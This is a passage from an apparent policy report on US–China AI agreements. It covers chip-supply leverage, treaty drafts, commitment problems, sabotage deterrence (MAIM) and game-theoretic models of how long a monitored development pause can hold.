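These limits are low. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the maximum compute. The limit on clusters is meant to make the limit on training hard to evade. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could break the training limit only very slowly.

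An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to approve every new decision. They would choose the head of a technical body that tracks chips and monitors training, and either could veto that body's decisions. They could invite other countries to their discussions and might later add members to the council. They would also pay the regular budget, as the two states in the last row of the table do. An earlier draft, on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It by two of MIRI's leaders, gave other countries more power. Under its *Article III*, a conference of all the parties elects the council.

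The need for consent protects the two leaders much better than anyone else. Short-notice inspections would need the council's approval, so either leader could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, though both would keep using their own intelligence services. Countries outside the agreement could not obtain chips in dangerous quantities. In a separate post, MIRI says they might also face economic sanctions and import bans on their AI services. The draft permits members to attack, as a last resort, a facility that is developing superintelligence.

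Smaller countries that joined would get benefits such as technical help and the use of members' computing clusters for safe purposes. But a country that now buys chips freely would lose that freedom as soon as the two leaders put the agreement into effect, and could not regain it by joining and then leaving. A member that leaves must give 12 months' notice and help to neutralise its own large clusters during that time. This exit clause is meant to prevent a state from resuming training, whereas Finke's, with four months' notice, is meant to allow it.

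Scher and colleagues expect other governments to join willingly once they understand the danger. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, most countries would be safer inside the agreement than in the race it replaced, and only those that judged the risk differently would feel coerced. Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement would give up the American technological lead, which IFP wants to lengthen. The United States would still rely on its other source of dominance, its hold over the chip supply.

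### How long chips give leverage

All these plans use access to chips to win or keep members, so they work only while outsiders cannot make chips, get them elsewhere or do without them.

Nobody is likely to replace the present suppliers soon. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Stockpiling doesn't help a buyer for long, because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next. In September 2024, Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. Two years later, IFP estimates that the United States still has 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power. It adds that even China's limited production has relied on American and allied equipment. IFP is arguing for tighter controls, but its estimate fits Belfield's forecast so far.

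Leaks have been a bigger problem than replacement. An advantage of 50 to 100 times in chip production has shrunk to about ten times in access to chips. IFP blames approved sales, smuggling, factories that may be supplying Chinese buyers through intermediaries, and cloud rentals. The White House has claimed that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. Much of this trade was legal, so the United States gave up some of its leverage without getting a promise in return.

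Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that an outsider needs. The computation required to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to the trend that Scher and colleagues cite. If an agreement's members made no progress, an outsider with a tenth of their computing power could match them in a little over two years at that rate, and one with a hundredth in a little over four. An isolated country probably could not keep up that pace alone, particularly if members stopped publishing their research, as the draft requires. But a single invention can save years. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

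Withholding chips can also weaken a supplier's leverage, because a country that cannot buy them has more reason to smuggle them, find methods that need fewer of them, and build its own industry. Belfield admits this but replies that existing export controls already create the same incentives. He also discusses a feature that would make a chip stop working, or work badly, unless it kept receiving permission from an outside party. This would extend a supplier's control to chips it had already sold, but it would also give every buyer a reason to look for a supplier that did not require the feature.

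The MIRI draft partly addresses this problem by including China, the country most likely to become an alternative supplier. A third country would have almost no other supplier while the two leading countries cooperated, but if they stopped, it could buy from whichever was willing to sell. The pressure on outsiders would therefore last only as long as the two leading countries agreed.

An American-led agreement has a similar weakness, because the United States does not control the supply of chips alone. It needs the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to refuse the same customers, and companies in those countries lose sales as a result. The United States could punish an ally that began to sell more freely, but it could not quickly replace ASML if that ally were the Netherlands.

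## The view that neither consent nor imposition will hold

Sceptics doubt the hope, shared by defenders of consent and defenders of dominance, that an agreement made now will still bind whichever party is stronger later. A member that has gained power can demand new terms, and the others know this before they sign. A party that expects to become relatively weaker may therefore reject an agreement that suits it now, and a party that joined under pressure may resist while it still can.

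### A promise the stronger side will not want to keep

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a bargain to fighting, but one side will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can hold that side to it.

Suppose one state is rising and another is declining. The rising state would like to promise never to exploit its future strength, because that might prevent an attack now. But once it is strong, it can demand more, and the other state will have to give way. The declining state may therefore fight early, even if it expects no attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

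Fearon's example is Europe in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but such a promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

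Neither side has to be greedy or misinformed for an agreement to fail. In Fearon's model, both sides agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly, so better information would not help them. Better information can even make a fight more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became readier to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Inspecting a rival's AI project could similarly confirm a government's worst fears.

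In AI, either party could be the rising one that threatens the other's position, the follower by catching up or the leader by getting close to a breakthrough.

### A worked example

Suppose two states share something worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, each loses 0.1 and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state has a 0.7 probability of winning a fight now, but only 0.2 in the second period.

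If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole stake, 1, in the first period. In the second period, the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then, 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1.1, so the declining state fights.

Both states would have done better with a deal that split the stake 0.7 to 0.3 in both periods. The declining state would have received 1.4 instead of 1.3, and the rising state 0.6 instead of 0.5. But the rising state could keep 0.9 in the second period by insisting on new terms, so the declining state had no reason to believe that the rising state would settle for 0.3.

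Different numbers can give a different result:

| | Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of fighting | Value of fighting now | Best peaceful offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Smaller decline | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Weaker at the start | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Somewhat costlier fight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Much costlier fight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

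With the other numbers unchanged, peace holds if the declining state's chance of winning later is at least 0.4. Slightly increasing the losses from fighting does not secure peace, because it also reduces what the declining state could insist on later. Those losses must reach 0.4 before peace becomes the better choice.

The result also depends on who sets the terms in the second period. If the declining state set them, it could claim up to 0.3, since the rising state would get only 0.7 by fighting. The peaceful offer would then be worth 1.3, just enough to remove the reason to fight. A lasting veto in a joint council, like the one MIRI's draft treaty gives both the United States and China, might provide some of the same protection, but only while the stronger state respected it.

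A state that expects to fall behind in AI could "fight" without going to war, by leaving an agreement, racing in breach of it or sabotaging a rival's data centres.

### When there is time to renegotiate

The first reply to the sceptics is that power may shift slowly enough for the parties to adjust their bargain. Powell shows that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together save by not fighting. Suppose that, in his model, a fight destroys a tenth of everything at stake and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining state then attacks if its chance of winning is going to fall by more than about 11 percentage points in a single period. A sudden fall of 50 points would lead to a fight, but the same fall in five steps of ten points, with a new bargain at each step, need not.

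A period in this model is roughly the time the parties need to agree on new terms. Two governments whose officials meet every month could therefore adjust to a change that would overwhelm two governments whose leaders meet once a year. Regular revisions might be enough if the American lead in AI continues to drift by a few months at a time, but they would not be if one side could leap ahead between meetings.

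A rising state can also slow the shift. Fearon notes that it may have an incentive to give away or limit some sources of its new strength, since this could save it from an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI leader might share computing power or cap its own, provided others could see it doing so.

Such transfers create a commitment problem of their own. In 1939 Finland refused to cede several tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the Winter War followed. A chip supplier may similarly fear that a follower given chips for joining a compact will use them to catch up and then demand better terms. But Powell describes Fearon's later result that concessions do not lead to war if each changes the balance of power only slightly. A supplier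 can deliver chips in small batches and stop at any time, whereas it cannot take back a finished model.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war in the Second World War, whereas Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will keep the peace while they grow stronger. The commitment problem is therefore better evidence that an agreement is at risk than that it will fail.

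### Sabotage in place of a treaty

A state that cannot trust a rival's promises might rely on its ability to sabotage the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that if any state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, rivals will disable its project before completion. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that the expectation of sabotage could stabilise relations without long treaty negotiations, as long as states recognised that they were in this standoff.

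This view rests on an extreme form of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, suggests why. Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over every other country, after which nobody could hold it to its earlier promises.

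The usual remedy for cheating, punishing it the next time the parties deal with each other, would not work in that case. Fearon compares the parties to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can rely on retaliating later, because the first shot may kill him.

In the worked example, sabotage was one way to fight. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of it will stop power from shifting. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and other states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They recommend a ladder of increasingly severe measures, talks about which activities would provoke sabotage, and better verification. They think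 the clearest case for sabotage would be fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

MAIM is meant to last for some years, until states can replace it with something easier to verify. It could also push reluctant states into an agreement. By this report's definition, that agreement would be an imposed compact, although rival powers would be imposing it on one another and none would need to be dominant.

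### Whether the threats would work

A government can use sabotage well only if it knows what its rivals are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments will know enough. They can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from new algorithms, which are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than comparable American models.

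Arnold worries about two mistakes. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, take this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and act too late. If each side fears that the other will attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their proposals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticises MAIM, agrees that a race also raises the risk of escalation. But the reply only partly answers Arnold, because although talks and verification would reduce mistakes, a state that had prepared its attacks in advance could act on a mistake more quickly.

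Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses its project whether it halts the work or has it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. With this answer, they seem to concede that losing the project is too small a penalty. *Superintelligence Strategy* does mention threats against assets unrelated to AI, which would raise the penalty but also make the standoff more like an ordinary military confrontation.

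According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an AI project would need enough security to keep its models away from criminals and terrorists, but not so much that rival states could no longer observe and sabotage it. It isn't obvious that any level meets both conditions. A foreign government may suspect that a laboratory improving its defences against thieves is preparing for a breakout.

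The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how quickly one side could pull ahead. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a very large one. David Abecassis fears this could happen within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

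If Wildeford and Delaney's criticism is right, the shift in power would be smaller, so sabotage would be less necessary and an ordinary treaty easier to keep. But if Abecassis's is right, neither sabotage nor a treaty would have much time to work.

Even a successful standoff might not last. *Against racing to AGI* expects it to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will probably continue to improve. The standoff's success would also depend on the main decision-makers already believing in the threat. Powell's article adds that a state may prefer to fight when deterring a rival indefinitely costs more than trying to remove the threat. That seems a real possibility if cheaper computing increases the number of projects the state has to watch.

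### The case for leaving the United States unbound

Other sceptics conclude that the United States should avoid binding agreements and stay ahead. McBride and Thierer (2025) make this argument in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published on the legal and security website Lawfare. Some of their reasons concern whether an agreement would last, and others whether the United States should want one even if everyone complied.

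They argue that states cheat on agreements when their security or prosperity is at risk, and that agreements will never bind illiberal states. They also expect verification to fail. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare and bulky components, but AI inspectors would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse to give.

Events since January 2025 have weakened part of this argument. McBride and Thierer noted that companies had refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access to their models. The joint British and American testing of July 2026 and the White House Accord suggest that companies have since become more willing to cooperate. But this cooperation is within one country or between allies, so it does not show that China would let American inspectors into its data centres, or that the United States would let Chinese inspectors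 into its own.

McBride and Thierer also mention that China refused to sign a non-binding blueprint on the military use of AI. This suggests that China might refuse to join an agreement, but it is weak evidence that China would cheat on one, because a government that felt free to ignore its promises would have lost nothing by signing.

McBride and Thierer also argue that an agreement is undesirable because limits on AI could restrict speech, countries do not agree on what "safe" or "fair" means, and the United States would give up benefits from its lead. Better verification would not answer any of these objections. A useful test of a sceptic's position is whether they would support a treaty that no one could secretly break. Hendrycks and Khoja, who want verification to make deterrence more stable, probably would if it prevented a bid for superintelligence, but McBride and Thierer might still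 refuse.

Doubt that a treaty would last is easy to confuse with doubt that it would serve American interests, because unequal compliance connects the two. If the United States kept its promises and China did not, the treaty would be both fragile and harmful to American interests. But if both countries abandoned it quickly, the United States would have little time to lose its lead because of it.

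The two groups of sceptics also give conflicting advice. McBride and Thierer want the United States to extend its lead so that no rival can set the terms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect a lead close to sole control of superintelligence to provoke sabotage. Which advice is better depends largely on how China would respond to an American advance, which McBride and Thierer say little about.

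### Agreements with less at stake

The commitment problem is much less serious for an agreement that barely affects the balance of power. Closing a channel for reporting AI accidents would not weaken a rival. In the worked example, the declining state's chance would fall from 0.7 to 0.2 with or without the channel. It might still attack for other reasons, but the channel would give it no extra motive.

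The sceptics still allow for agreements of this kind. McBride and Thierer call dialogue on AI safety "wise" and object only to formal limits. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to keep talking about how they would respond to specific developments.

Even a warning channel requires some trust, since a state could send a false report to cover an attack. But the receiving state can check some reports against what it sees on its own networks, and it can stop sharing details if the other side abuses them. Either side could usually survive one deception, so both could learn from experience whether to trust each other, unlike Fearon's gunslingers, who never get the chance.

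## Whether a wide capability lead lengthens or shortens an agreement

When two countries pause AI development together, a wide capability lead gives the leader a longer response window, because a follower that starts far behind takes longer to catch up. But a follower that expects to lose a race may also gain little from an agreement, which would make it more tempted to cheat. Gan (2026) quantifies both effects in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

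The paper is a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University. It offers a test for proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In the version Gan analyzes, both countries stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

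The follower starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to pick up and its progress slows. If the leader stays at the same level, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

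If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, it would catch up in ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops. A follower that relied only on its own research would close a six-month gap in six months, while one that owed four-fifths of its progress to diffusion would take about twice as long.

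The leader's 12-month advantage shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips, even though nobody trains stronger models. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. Under these assumptions, a follower that starts cheating one year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months.

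The visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout the pause. In the cases Powell studied, one side visibly grows stronger, whereas here only the capacity for a breakout grows. A fixed standard for detection can therefore become too loose. Inspectors who promise to find any violation within a year would be fast enough on the first day of the pause. But if the follower started cheating at month 12 and the inspectors found out ten months later, they would be too late even though they had met the one-year standard.

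### What each side stands to gain

The leader proposes how closely the two countries should monitor each other, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, each pays for its share of the monitoring, then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. A country that catches the other in time can restart its own programme, which turns the secret advance into an ordinary race.

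Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for full strategic control. He assumes that they would split control equally whether they race or keep the agreement, so each has 1 + 2 = 3 at stake either way. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

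| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A country cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

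### How much monitoring the agreement needs

Suppose the follower cheats, and let *q* be the probability that the leader does not find out in time. The follower gets 3.2 with probability *q* and 1.0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 + 2.2*q*. Complying yields 2.5, so the follower gains nothing by cheating if *q* is at most 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

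Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings per month that a cheater would face. If findings arrive at random, the chance of none in a response window of *w* months is *e*^(−*mw*). For that chance to be at most 0.68, *mw* must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, the countries need 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring the two countries will accept. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The agreement can hold only if monitoring within that limit is enough to deter cheating.

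The shortest window in which both conditions can be met is 6.89 months, which is 0.383 divided by the ceiling. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
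| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would leave each with less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Forcing the follower to stay would not help, because the leader would want to leave too. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, more than three times as long as this example allows.

Even before month 18.9, the monitoring is only strong enough to make cheating leave the follower worse off on average. If the follower cheated, it would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Keeping that figure below 10 percent would require 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, over three times the rate either side would accept. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium of the game, so the result shows only that an agreement is possible.

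### How a gap buys time

To see what happens when the countries are more alike, Gan keeps the six-month lag but gives the follower stronger research of its own and less diffusion. The table gives the follower's research speed as a fraction of what the leader's would be at the same capability and date.

| Follower's own research speed | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
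|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 (half the leader's compute) | 6.0 | never |
| 1.00 (the same compute) | 4.4 | never |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the baseline cost. If monitoring were half as expensive, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and the two countries could at least begin an agreement.

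On its own, the follower in the main example can do only as much research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. Current estimates put China's AI computing power at between a tenth and a sixteenth of America's. If Chinese researchers used theirs as well as American researchers do, their own research would run at roughly 0.25 to 0.32 of the American speed, and interpolating in the table suggests a pause would hold for about six to nine months. This estimate is rough because Gan's scenario begins when AI can already automate machine learning engineering.

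A lead in capability can substitute for a lead in compute. Without diffusion, the agreement would start only if a follower with the same compute as the leader were at least 11.6 months behind. The minimum lag would fall to 7.3 months if the follower had half the leader's compute, and to 4.9 months if it had a quarter.

If the two countries are equally capable, a cheater takes the lead as soon as it starts cheating, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. An agreement between equals is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a breakout becomes decisive once the cheater has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first six months, the agreement never works. If it takes 12 months of such progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

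These results seem to support the Institute for Progress and others who want a longer American lead before negotiating. In the main example, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Stopping methods from leaking would therefore delay China more than slowing the growth of its chip supply, though Gan does not estimate either policy's cost or feasibility.

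But a long lead also makes the leader less dependent on an agreement. In the same scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader can cut this risk to 29 percent by pausing alone for 12 months, compared with 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. The follower's cooperation matters mainly for a longer pause, since a two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent. All of these figures are for the case where the first country to complete its programme can end the danger from the other's. If it cannot, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79 percent risk.

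### How an expected victory shortens the agreement

A country with a large lead would probably win more than half of the control in a race. Gan varies that share while holding the follower's catch-up time constant.

| Leader's share of control in a race | Critical window (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.39 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 11.15 | 2.9 |

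If the leader's share is 60 percent, the follower has 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 at stake instead of 3. A joint pause is worth 2.14 to the follower and a race 0.76, but a successful breakout is still worth 3.2 because it would bring full control. The follower gains less from cooperating (1.38 instead of 1.5) and more from undetected cheating (2.44 instead of 2.2). Deterring it therefore takes a 43 percent chance of detection instead of 32 percent, and it will pay for less monitoring. By the same formulas, the agreement fails from the first day if the leader's share exceeds about 62 percent.

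A wider lead should therefore lengthen an agreement by slowing the follower's catch-up and shorten it by worsening the follower's prospects. Gan notes that the two effects would oppose each other but does not link them, so his model does not give the net effect. The shift from 50 to 60 percent shortens the agreement by 16 months, which suggests that the second effect could easily be larger.

A wide lead shortens the agreement because the model assumes that the agreement divides control as a race would. A leader could instead offer the other country a larger share. Gan does not work out this case, but his formulas can be applied to it. Suppose the leader would win 60 percent of control in a race but accepts an equal split under the agreement. The agreement then lasts until about month 17 instead of month 2.9. The leader loses little at the start, when its payoff after monitoring costs falls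 from 1.58 to 1.51, because the two countries can deter cheating with less monitoring.

Alternatively, the leader could keep its 60 percent and punish the follower for refusing, so that the follower accepts more monitoring than it would choose. The leader itself would give up monitoring at 0.06 findings a month, and the agreement would last until about month nine. In this example, the agreement lasts longer if the leader concedes an equal split than if it coerces the follower. But an equal split is a promise about who will control the technology later, and Fearon expects a stronger party to break such promises. The follower would value the promise only if something credibly restrained the leader from breaking it.

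### What else moves the date

The cost of monitoring matters more than almost anything else in the main example.

| Change to the main example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's cheating also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
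| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |

With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement still holds at month 31.8, when the game stops applying. By then, the pause would end on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. In the second-to-last row of the table, this window also shrinks and becomes the tighter limit. A leader that wants a long agreement therefore has to worry about how quickly it could itself cheat, as well as about the follower.

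Because growing compute shortens the window, the countries could also agree to stop adding chips. If research capacity stayed constant, a breakout in the second year would take as long as one on the first day. MIRI's draft treaty would put large clusters under monitoring, and the shrinking window is a further reason to limit their growth. Gan treats the growth of compute as given and does not examine such a limit.

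Equal safety research works by making the joint pause more valuable. The follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement requires it to match that rate, the simulated risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game. A joint pause is then worth 2.6, so each side is less tempted to cheat and will accept a higher monitoring cost. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety work raises that cost by less than 27 percent.

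### When the danger is larger or smaller

The risks in the game are lower than those in the surrounding scenario, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed the higher figure, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather wait than race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement could hold from then until month 10.4.

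If a race carried a much lower risk of catastrophe, such as 28 percent, the threat would be believable from the start, but avoiding the race would be worth less. The countries would therefore stop paying for monitoring almost immediately, at month 0.1. If monitoring cost half as much, they would stop at month 5.3.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that can each speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The risk of disaster rises as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of safety research. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible, and at high risk the firms no longer race.

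The models differ in what restrains a firm or country tempted to advance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms fear that their own progress might cause a disaster, so greater danger restrains them even if nobody threatens them. In Gan's game, a lone breakout remains attractive, and only the other side's response deters it. Greater danger makes that response less believable. Which model fits better depends on whether governments would regard winning alone as a prize or a disaster, which also determines whether Katzke and Futerman's race is a trust dilemma.

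Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while before releasing them, because a longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. A short response window has a similar effect, although their model has no inspectors. While the follower races, their leader stops at a chosen distance beyond safety research and waits for safety or its rival to catch up, rather than trying to preserve its lead.

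### How far to trust the dates

Readers can reproduce most of the figures in the game by hand from the four payoffs. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the results. The inputs are more uncertain. He has no evidence for how much governments value survival or control, and he also assumes the cost of monitoring. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration, and the useful results are whether it moves earlier or later as the inputs change.

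What counts as a decisive breakout also matters. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower passes it. But in his simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated from the start would still reach the final milestone first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nothing to learn from the leader, and its own research is slow. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. Timing matters most if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military crisis.

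The game covers a single review period, so it leaves out renewal and renegotiation. These might make cooperation easier, since a government that expects to deal with its rival again has more to lose by cheating. Other simplifications make cooperation look easier than it would be. Every finding in the model is true and public, which is a strong assumption if only one party can verify compliance. The model also counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets a country might reveal to inspectors, which could matter more to a military rival.

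### When the leader is the one that refuses

In Gan's unequal cases the follower has the most reason to cheat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on chips that could prove or enforce how their owners use them, describe a situation in which the leader is harder to satisfy. Their model has two countries and three quantities:

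- *U* is the value of winning a race safely, where keeping the agreement is worth 1.
- *D* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe.
- *W* is the probability that the country that breaks the agreement first wins the race.

Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth *U*(1 − *D*)*W*, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie correctly calculate that, for a prize of 1.5 and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. The threshold is 70 percent if the risk is 5 percent. They think verification could keep the chance of winning near 50 percent, because the other side would respond quickly.

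Their remaining threshold is wrong as printed. They state that the agreement is stable whatever the chance of winning if *D* exceeds 1/*U*, but setting *W* to 1 in their own condition shows that *D* must exceed 1 − 1/*U*. For a prize of 1.5, the risk therefore has to exceed 33 percent, not 67 percent. The two thresholds are equal when the prize is 2, and for larger prizes the printed one is too low. With a prize of 4, it is 25 percent, but preventing cheating requires a risk above 75 percent.

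Aarne and Petrie use the same condition to ask whether a country would join an agreement in the first place. They suggest that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join. With their own main figures it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for the agreement. The leader would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the follower offered concessions that raised the agreement's value by more than 8 percent.

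This result differs from Gan's because the two models divide the agreement's benefits differently. Aarne and Petrie give both countries the same value from cooperating, so the one that would probably win a race gives up more by joining. Gan lets the leader keep its larger share, which leaves the follower dissatisfied. In both models, an unequal lead gives one party less reason to cooperate, and the terms determine which one. Negotiators would have to find a division that makes the leader willing to join and still keeps the follower from cheating.

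Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government would probably prefer defeat by a rival to extinction, and that this preference would make cheating more tempting. If they valued losing at 0.3 instead of 0, their threshold would fall from 74 percent to about 68 percent.

The leader can divide the benefits by sharing some of its technology. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a pact in which a follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when being first is very valuable, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to share, and a follower that is close behind would rather try to win.

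### Learning how close the race is

The models so far assume that each side knows how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They study a race to a dangerous military technology with no agreement in place, so their results concern safety during a race, not how long an agreement lasts. The results are still relevant to verification, because it tells the parties about each other's progress.

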